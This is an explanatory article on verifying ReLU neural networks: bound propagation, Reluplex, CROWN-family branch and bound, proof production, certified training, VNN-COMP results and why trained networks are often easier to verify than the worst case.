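On the small box, both sums are always positive, so both ReLUs are active and a single linear program can check any linear specification. On the large box, both ReLUs are *unstable*, meaning the computed bounds don't determine whether they are active or inactive. All four activation patterns occur there. For example, the input (1, 0) makes both ReLUs active, and (0, 0.3) makes both inactive. Only unstable ReLUs add cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, has at most 2^20 cases, or about a million.

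Intervals are quick to compute, but they don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the two ReLUs. On the large box, the first ReLU can reach 1.6 and the second can reach 1, so intervals give an upper bound of 2.6. The true maximum is 1.6, because the first ReLU reaches its upper bound only when $x_2$ is high, and the second only when $x_2$ is low.

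These errors grow quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used plain intervals for some of the inner bounds of digit classifiers with 256 units per layer. The final bounds differed from those of a more precise method by less than $10^{-7}$ for a network with two layers, by up to 6 with four, and by almost 800 with six.

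### The mixed-integer encoding

As with tree ensembles, a verifier can write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program and leave the search to a general-purpose solver. Suppose that bound propagation has shown that a ReLU's incoming sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The usual encoding gives the ReLU a variable $d$, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and requires its output $y$ to satisfy

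$$
\begin{aligned}
& y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z \\
& y \le u\,d, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - d) \\
& d \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

If $d = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le z$, which together with $y \ge z$ gives $y = z$. If $d = 0$, the third inequality becomes $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$. In each case, the other upper bound on $y$ excludes nothing, because $z$ already lies between $l$ and $u$. A stable ReLU needs no such variable, because a single equation describes it.

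The solver starts by letting $d$ be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The possible pairs $(z, y)$ then fill a triangle. Two of its sides are the two pieces of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line that joins their ends:

$$y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, a ReLU with $z = 0$ can have any output from 0 to 0.5 in this relaxed problem, although its real output is 0. With $l = -10$ and $u = 10$, the output can be as high as 5. Loose bounds therefore make the relaxed problem less accurate, so the solver has to fix more of the $d$ variables before it can rule anything out. For this reason, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier described below, computes tight bounds before it solves a mixed-integer program. It uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks.

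### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. Simplex lets variables temporarily fall outside their allowed ranges and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU's incoming sum $z$ and output $y$ as separate variables and also lets them temporarily violate $y = \max(0, z)$.

Their worked example uses the tiny network whose two ReLUs receive $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$. The network's output is the sum of the ReLU outputs, $y_1 + y_2$. The verifier checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1, starting with every variable set to 0.

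1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output has to equal $y_1 + y_2$, so it raises $y_1$ to 0.5 too.
2. The first ReLU now has $y_1 = 0.5$ but $z_1 = 0$. Reluplex repairs it by raising $z_1$ to 0.5.
3. Since $z_1$ must equal $x$, it raises $x$ to 0.5.
4. Since $z_2$ must equal $-x$, it lowers $z_2$ to −0.5. The second ReLU's output of 0 is still correct.

All the conditions now hold, and $x = 0.5$ is the answer. Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLUs were active.

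Repairs can also repeat in a cycle, with each one breaking something that an earlier one fixed. Reluplex therefore splits on any ReLU it has repaired five times. A split creates two subproblems, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Repeated splitting eventually determines whether each ReLU is active or inactive, so the search always ends.

After a split, Reluplex uses the new assumption to tighten the bounds on other variables. It can use bounds on a ReLU's output to tighten those on its input, as well as the reverse. For example, if a ReLU's incoming sum is at most 7 but its output is at most 5, then the sum must also be at most 5. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive.

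When the bounds contradict each other, for instance because a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Reluplex works out which splits caused the contradiction. If Reluplex has made eight splits but the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three at once instead of trying their other halves. Solvers for logic formulas had used this technique, called conflict analysis, since the 1990s.

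### The aircraft tests of 2017

The ACAS Xu networks were a natural first test. The original system was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes, but they give advice for a continuous range of situations rather than for a finite set of table entries.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. For each query, a solver had four hours to determine whether one output could reach a given value.

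| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 | |

Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, was fastest on the queries it could answer without splitting, and timed out on all the others. The answer to every query was "yes", so this comparison doesn't measure how well the solvers can prove that a network is safe.

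The next tests included safety proofs. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, and the first specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 1,522,384 splits and about 110 hours in total, or roughly 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network on average. That is slow, but 37,000 splits is far fewer than the $2^{300}$ conceivable activation patterns.

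Reluplex also found counterexamples, though not all of them revealed a fault in the network. A second specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory in a similar situation, and 35 networks violated it. This later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Another counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

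Finally, Katz and colleagues checked one network for local robustness around five points. The table gives the results for two of them. The radius is the largest change allowed to any input.

| Radius | First point | Fifth point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | robust, 57 s | robust, 6 s |
| 0.025 | robust, 609 s | robust, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | robust, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | robust, 4,344 s |
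| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | robust, 14,560 s |

At the fifth point, a tenfold increase in the radius made the proof about 2,400 times slower. A larger box leaves more ReLUs unstable, and each can double the number of cases. At the first point, the slowest query was the proof at 0.025. A search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every case.

### Linear relaxations

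Most of the strongest verifiers since then have replaced the simplex method with a more precise kind of bound propagation. CROWN, for example, bounds the output of each unstable ReLU from above and below with two straight lines instead of an interval. The upper line is the long side of the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding. The lower line gives the bound $y \ge \alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

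CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its bounding lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. Maximizing this function over a box takes no search, because setting each input to the right end of its range, lower or upper, gives the maximum.

For the network that computes $|x|$ on inputs from −1 to 1, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. Their sum is 1, so CROWN proves that the output never exceeds 1, whereas interval bounds gave an upper limit of 2. CROWN's bound is tighter because both lines are functions of $x$, so the rise in one cancels the fall in the other.

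The lower bound for this network depends on the slopes. With slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the output is at least $x$, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the two lines cancel and give the correct bound, 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each ReLU's slope step by step to find the best bound it can, much as training adjusts weights.

All of these bounds are sound, but they may be too loose to prove a true specification. In the example with $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.4$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, suppose the specification is that the sum of the two ReLUs never exceeds 1.9 on the large box. The upper lines are

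$$y_1 \le 0.8\,(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y_2 \le 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

and their sum reaches 2.1 at (1, 1). This is better than the 2.6 from intervals but still too high, so the verifier has to split.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound alternates between computing bounds and splitting the problem into subproblems. If the bounds prove the specification for a subproblem, the verifier discards that subproblem and every activation pattern it contains. Otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem again. The search ends when the verifier has discarded every subproblem or found a counterexample.

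Suppose the verifier splits on the second ReLU. If this ReLU is active, its output is $x_1 - x_2$, and the total is at most $1.8x_1 - 0.2x_2$, which never exceeds 1.8. If it is inactive, only the first ReLU contributes, and the total is at most 1.6. Both bounds are below 1.9, so one split proves the specification without examining all four patterns.

Splitting on the first ReLU would have been worse, because the bound stays at 2.1 in the half where that ReLU is active, and the verifier would have to split again. A real network may have thousands of ReLUs, and verifiers choose one using a rule of thumb that estimates which split will improve the bounds most.

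Splitting on the first ReLU also shows a weakness of simple bound propagation. In the half where this ReLU is inactive, the output is at most $0.5(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, which reaches 1 at the input (1, 0). But this input makes the first ReLU active, so it doesn't belong to this half. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the basic method treats each ReLU separately and cannot pass on the condition that a split imposes, which here is $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.4$.

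A 2021 method called β-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. Since $0.4 - x_1 - x_2$ is never negative in this half, adding $\beta$ times this amount can only raise the bound there, for any $\beta \ge 0$. The bound therefore stays valid. With $\beta = 0.5$, it becomes

$$0.5\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 0.5\,(0.4 - x_1 - x_2) = 0.7 - x_2$$

which is at most 0.7 instead of 1. The verifier tunes the multipliers $\beta$ together with the slopes $\alpha$, hence the name α,β-CROWN.

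A verifier can split the range of an input instead of splitting on a ReLU. Smaller boxes have fewer unstable ReLUs, and the straight lines fit the remaining ones more closely. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range has little effect, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs.

### What GPUs changed

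β-CROWN's bounds need only matrix multiplications, with no linear program to solve for each subproblem. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do many such multiplications at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously on one GPU. The bound for each may be looser than the one a linear program would give, but a verifier can afford many more splits if each costs so little.

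Memory then becomes a limit. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the slopes used more memory than the weights, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each ReLU.

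### Stronger bounds and learned conflicts

GPUs make each subproblem faster to solve, but the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Much recent work therefore aims to extract more information from each split.

One way is to turn a failed branch into a new constraint. Suppose a verifier proves that no counterexample has ReLU 3 active and ReLU 8 inactive. In the variables of the mixed-integer encoding, this means

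$$d_3 \le d_8$$

This inequality, called a cutting plane, holds for every counterexample, so the verifier can use it in the rest of the search. BICCOS, added to α,β-CROWN in 2024, derives cutting planes from the search tree this way and uses them to tighten bounds even before the first split.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which records dependencies between ReLUs as logical clauses, such as "ReLU 3 is inactive or ReLU 8 is active". It uses conflict-driven clause learning, as practical solvers for 3-SAT do. If the search later makes ReLU 3 active, NeuralSAT immediately makes ReLU 8 active too. It can also restart the search and keep the clauses it has learned.

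*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists Clip-and-Verify as that year's main addition to α,β-CROWN. The method removes parts of the input box that cannot contain a counterexample. In the example, the half with the first ReLU inactive requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.4$, so neither input can exceed 0.4. On this smaller box, $z_2$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the bound on the output drops from 0.7 to 0.4, which is the true maximum for this half. Clip-and-Verify can also greatly reduce the number of subproblems on hard queries.

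Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes bounds with semidefinite programming, which is more powerful than linear programming but takes more computation. It uses them to verify robustness to input changes limited by straight-line distance. Without any splits, the method did better on the paper's benchmarks than β-CROWN and BICCOS, which were allowed to search for 150 seconds per query. The comparison doesn't cover the more common specifications that limit the change to each input separately.

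α,β-CROWN was still the top verifier in 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the runner-up was vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months by having Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write the program. It combines many of the methods above, including mixed-integer programs, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. The third-placed verifier, PyRAT, propagates zonotopes, which are shapes that record how different values depend on the same sources of uncertainty.

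### Short counterexamples and long proofs

Checking a counterexample only requires running it through the network, though rounding can affect the result. The 2026 competition runs every reported counterexample in the same version of the same software. If the output misses the bad set by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another verifier that answered "safe".

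A "safe" answer is much harder to check. The evidence is the whole search tree, which can be exponentially large, with a reason why each branch contains no counterexample. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that if every safe network had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP.

Users have reason to want such a proof because bugs and rounding errors can make a verifier's answer wrong. Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 simplex steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

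Isac and colleagues therefore made the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, write down its search tree so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Their example is a network with two ReLUs in a row:

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y_1 = \max(0, z_1), \quad z_2 = -2y_1, \quad y_2 = \max(0, z_2)$$

The input $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3, $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and an output $y_2$ between 0.25 and 0.5 is bad. The proof tree has three branches, each of which ends in a contradiction:

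- If the first ReLU is inactive, then $z_1 \le 0$. But $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0. But a bad output is at least 0.25.
- If both are active, then $z_2 \ge 0$. But $z_2 = -2(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at most −2.

For larger networks, a contradiction may involve hundreds of equations and be hard to spot. Farkas' lemma, a classic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees a compact way to record it. Whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, there are multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction. For the third branch, the relevant equations are

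$$x_1 - x_2 - z_1 = 0, \qquad -z_2 - 2y_1 = 0, \qquad z_1 - y_1 = 0$$

Multiplying the three equations by −2, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - z_2 = 0$. The left side is at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so it can never be 0. The proof stores only the three multipliers. The checker multiplies, adds and compares, and also confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou answered "safe" to 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million branches in total. The checker rejected 77 branches, but a slower solver with exact arithmetic showed that none of the 77 contained a counterexample, so Marabou's answers were still correct. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. This understates the full overhead, because they had to turn off the parts of Marabou for which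 they could not yet produce proofs.

### Smaller proofs and more trustworthy checkers

Proofs get much longer when a verifier also has to justify every bound it tightens, and many of these bounds turn out to be irrelevant. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the bounds it depends on and delete the rest. On the ACAS Xu networks, this reduced the average proof from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 59,000, and a further step that drops dispensable bounds reduced it to 53,000. The table shows the results of the first step alone on the 180 queries, with 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour limit.

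| Result | All bounds kept | Unused bounds deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with proof | 82 | 107 |
| Counterexample | 41 | 44 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 |

The same analysis can speed up the search, because the multipliers show which splits a contradiction depends on. In the example with two ReLUs in a row, the second branch fails only because the second ReLU is inactive, whatever the state of the first. The verifier can therefore learn that the second ReLU must be active in any counterexample. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logic formulas that learns clauses in this way, each with its own proof.

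PICID writes its proofs in a standard format, and an independent checker called Carcara can verify them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error. But the proofs don't cover the preprocessing that turns the network into equations and simplifies them, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

The checker may have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker proved correct in Imandra, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The checker doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) instead proves properties of a verifier called VERAPAK. It shows that the part that divides up the input space always finishes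 and works correctly, but the proof doesn't cover the interchangeable programs that check each piece.

Another way to shorten a proof is to start from a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging units with similar ranges and widening the biases in the next layer to cover the difference. The merged network gives a range of outputs that always includes the original output. A complete proof has one part showing that the merged network is safe and another showing that its ranges cover the original. If the merged network has a counterexample that the original doesn't share, the verifier undoes some of the merging and tries again. Elboher and colleagues had not yet tested how much this saves.

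## Why trained models are often easier than the worst case

The number of unstable ReLUs limits how many cases an exact verifier has to check, however large the network is. If bound propagation leaves $k$ ReLUs unstable over the allowed inputs, only these add cases, so at most $2^k$ activation patterns remain. Each pattern needs one linear program per condition on the output. The maximum is 1,024 patterns for $k = 10$, which a computer can check easily, but about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for $k = 300$.

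This theorem holds for every ReLU network, trained or not. It doesn't imply that trained networks have few unstable ReLUs, which has to be measured, or that networks with many unstable ReLUs are hard to verify. For example, a network can compute the average absolute value of 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1 using 2,000 ReLUs. All of them are unstable, but CROWN's straight-line bounds prove, without splitting any of them, that the output never exceeds 1.

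### Small regions and wide margins

The size of the input region affects $k$ directly. Suppose that a ReLU in the first hidden layer receives the sum $z_0$ at the original input and has incoming weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. If every input can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the sum can be anywhere in the range

$$z_0 \pm \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

and the ReLU is unstable only if this range includes zero. With 784 pixels and weights of average size 0.02, the range extends 0.16 to either side of $z_0$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and 1.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the values of $z_0$ are spread evenly around zero, the larger region makes about ten times as many of these ReLUs unstable. Going from 10 unstable ReLUs to 100 raises the limit on the number of patterns from 1,024 to about $10^{30}$. In deeper layers the ranges usually grow faster still, because they start from bounds that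 are already too wide. This fits the aircraft tests of 2017, where proofs took much longer at larger radii.

A wide margin doesn't change $k$, but it lets the verifier stop while its bounds are still loose. In the earlier example with two unstable ReLUs, the true maximum was 1.6 and CROWN's first bound was 2.1. With the same bounds, proving that the output stays below 2.2 takes no splits, below 1.9 takes one, and below 1.7 takes two. A network that breaks its specification by a lot is also easy to check, because many inputs are then counterexamples and a simple search will probably find one. The hardest queries should be those where the network only just meets or breaks its specification.

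*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives evidence for both effects. Its verifier first computes quick interval bounds for every ReLU, then uses slower methods, such as linear programming, only on the ReLUs that are still unstable. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier exact verifiers at finding the nearest counterexample, and it could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the others.

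Tjeng and colleagues also compared solving times across networks. The average time rose with the number of unstable ReLUs and fell when the bounds could rule out more wrong labels in advance, a sign of wide margins. The total number of ReLUs predicted solving time poorly. These correlations come from a few networks that also differed in design and training, so they don't isolate the effect of stability.

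### Training for stable ReLUs

A more direct test is to change the number of unstable ReLUs on purpose. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) did this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each ReLU whose incoming sum lies between $l$ and $u$, they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u)$$

The product $l\,u$ of the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input is negative if the ReLU is unstable and positive if the range lies on one side of zero. A range from −1 to 2 adds about 0.76 to the training loss, and a range from 1 to 2 adds about −1, so minimizing the loss favors ranges away from zero. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the gain from making most weights zero, which had already made some intractable queries solvable. Because Xiao and colleagues intervened on stability instead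 of just observing it, their result is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be.

Certified training goes further and builds a verifier's bounds into the training itself. The basic method uses plain intervals to compute an upper limit on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, over all allowed changes to a training image. It then minimises

$$\kappa \cdot (\text{loss on the original image}) + (1 - \kappa) \cdot (\text{upper limit on the loss})$$

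where $\kappa$ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. Newer methods replace part of this calculation with an attack. One called MTL-IBP swaps the loss on the original image for the loss on an altered image that the attack finds, while another, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around such an image.

Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, but training methods based on them currently give the best results, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. This is plausibly because the network adapts to the interval bounds during training until they are fairly tight.

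This training lowers accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives figures for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. They use CNN-7, the standard test design in this field, or a wider version of it. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The second column gives the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

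| Images | Change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

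Ordinary training produces classifiers that label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a classifier that gets 57% right gives up a lot of accuracy for provable robustness to changes of 8/255. On the other hand, the verifier settled about 95% of the 60,000 queries. The table also shows that a small region doesn't guarantee an easy query. The verifier left fewer images undecided for the networks trained for changes of 8/255 than for those trained for 2/255, although the region is four times as wide in every pixel. Training for the larger region seems to have simplified the networks enough to more than offset the region's size.

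Published results for certified training may be too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although part of the drop may come from having fewer images left to train on. They also gave each method the same automated search over settings, with 300 trials per task. Older methods did much better than their reputation suggested, and one from 2020 gained almost 6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. At 8/255, the newer methods barely improved on the original interval method.

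Verifying the finished networks also takes a long time. In the same study, α,β-CROWN ran for 1,311 hours on the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, it ran for 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked best. Most of the extra time apparently went into queries that the verifier couldn't finish anyway.

### The verification competition

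VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, offers the broadest evidence about which trained networks current programs can handle. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related queries form a benchmark. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The rules normally cap a benchmark at six hours in total, which leaves about three and a half minutes per query if there are 100 of them.

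The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended one. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again and correctly answered 3,164 queries (94%). It answered every query in 13 benchmarks.

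The table shows how much difficulty varied between benchmarks in 2026. SuperSimple is a basic verifier that Kaulen entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits. The time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
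| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 100 s | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 30 s | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 35 |
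| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query about a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the large network's specifications allow only a single pixel to change, so most of its units can barely vary. Transformers contain operations, such as the softmax in their attention layers, that remain nonlinear however many cases the verifier considers, so the $2^k$ argument doesn't apply to them.

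Five image-classification benchmarks accounted for 190 of the 209 regular-track queries that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. These were the last four in the table and a set of 60 queries about the six networks with certified training. Kaulen chose those 60 to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

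Counterexamples accounted for 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 correct answers, and for 127 of the 152 on the classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Many trained networks are therefore easy to check because they break the rule in a way that is easy to find. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs of safety. This fits the expectation that margins matter, since about half of all queries needed no splitting and the rest were mostly proofs.

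In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186, taking less than two minutes on each query. The networks hadn't changed, so the queries had been hard partly because of the algorithms and hardware available in 2017.

### How the competition selects its problems

A solved share of 94% doesn't mean verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. Benchmark proposers have reason to pick problems that some verifiers can solve within the time limit, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 benchmarks. Teams may also tune their programs to each benchmark.

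Some proposers also simplified the networks. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to analyse. The object detector in another benchmark is a version of YOLO with a much smaller network at its core. One benchmark uses a special kind of ReLU network already known to be suitable for fast verification.

Other choices make the problems harder than a random sample would be. For the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that CROWN alone could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing there. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. Because the problems were selected in both directions, the overall percentage is weak evidence about typical networks. The 60,000 queries about networks with certified training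 are more informative because they cover every test image, but those networks were trained to be easy to verify.

Removing the known counterexamples also makes a verifier's mistakes harder to detect. A verifier called ACT received full points for reporting "safe" on all 200 transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples. Its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Until someone confirms ACT's answers, 123 is the safer estimate of how many of these queries exact verifiers can solve.

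### Are unstable ReLUs the right measure?

A benchmark called ReluSplitter changes the number of unstable ReLUs without changing what the network computes. Its program takes a network and a specification and rewrites stable ReLUs as unstable ones. For example, a ReLU whose incoming sum $z$ always lies between 1 and 3 is active and outputs $z$. The same value equals

$$2 + \max(0,\ z - 2) - \max(0,\ 2 - z)$$

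which contains two ReLUs that are both unstable. Repeating this trick 100 times adds 200 to $k$ and leaves every output as it was. The designers of ReluSplitter say that such changes make the specification harder to verify, which supports the idea that instability itself slows verifiers down. Still, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark. NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

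The networks built from 3-SAT formulas are a harder test of the idea. In the nine-ReLU network for the running formula, every ReLU is unstable over the unit cube, and the same is probably true of most ReLUs in the competition's version. Its largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, which gives up to 700 ReLUs. Four verifiers still solved all 100 queries, with an average time limit of 100 seconds. Even the networks from the hardness proof can be easy at this size, and $2^k$ badly overestimates the work needed to verify them. NNV, another entrant, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove the network safe for any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, as we would expect if short evidence exists only for unsafe networks.

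A small $k$ is therefore enough to make verification easy, but it isn't necessary. A better measure would be the number of ReLUs the verifier has to split on. That number also depends on the margin, the bounds and the order of the splits, and nobody knows how to compute it without running the search.

### The comparison with SAT solvers

SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether logic formulas are satisfiable, show a similar gap between theory and practice. They routinely solve formulas with millions of variables that engineers generate to check chip designs and software. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with only several hundred variables, so the industrial formulas must have some structure that makes them easier to solve.

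Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi review the proposed explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (2020). They look for a measure of structure that predicts solving times on real formulas, along with a proof that formulas are easy when the measure is favourable. The best-known candidates tend to meet only one of these requirements.

One possible explanation is that these formulas have a small backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a fast method settle the rest of the formula. If a backdoor of $b$ variables is known, trying all their values provably takes at most $2^b$ fast checks, whatever the size of the formula. Researchers have found backdoors of a few dozen variables or fewer in industrial formulas with thousands of variables. But finding the smallest backdoor is itself a hard problem, so it is difficult to test how well its size predicts solving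 time. A small backdoor also doesn't explain how a solver would find it.

The unstable ReLUs of a network are a backdoor in the same sense, because linear programming can solve the rest of the problem once their states are fixed. Verification has an advantage here, since bound propagation identifies this set quickly. Much smaller backdoors may exist, since Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, or about 30 of the 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

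Treewidth measures how close a formula's graph is to a tree. In this graph, each variable is a point, and a link joins any two variables that share a clause. Consider a long chain of clauses in which the first contains variables 1, 2 and 3, the next contains 2, 3 and 4, and so on. A program can go through the chain from left to right and store only the combinations of values for the last two variables that are still possible. There are at most four of these, even if the chain has a million variables. In general, the running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the length of the formula. This too is a theorem, but many industrial formulas that solvers handle easily have a large treewidth, so small treewidth can't be the main reason solvers do well in practice.

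Exploiting low treewidth looks even less promising for neural networks. In a fully connected network, every ReLU is linked to every ReLU in the next layer, so the treewidth is at least the width of the narrower of two neighbouring layers, which is 50 for ACAS Xu. The algorithm would also have to store ranges of real numbers instead of a few combinations of true and false.

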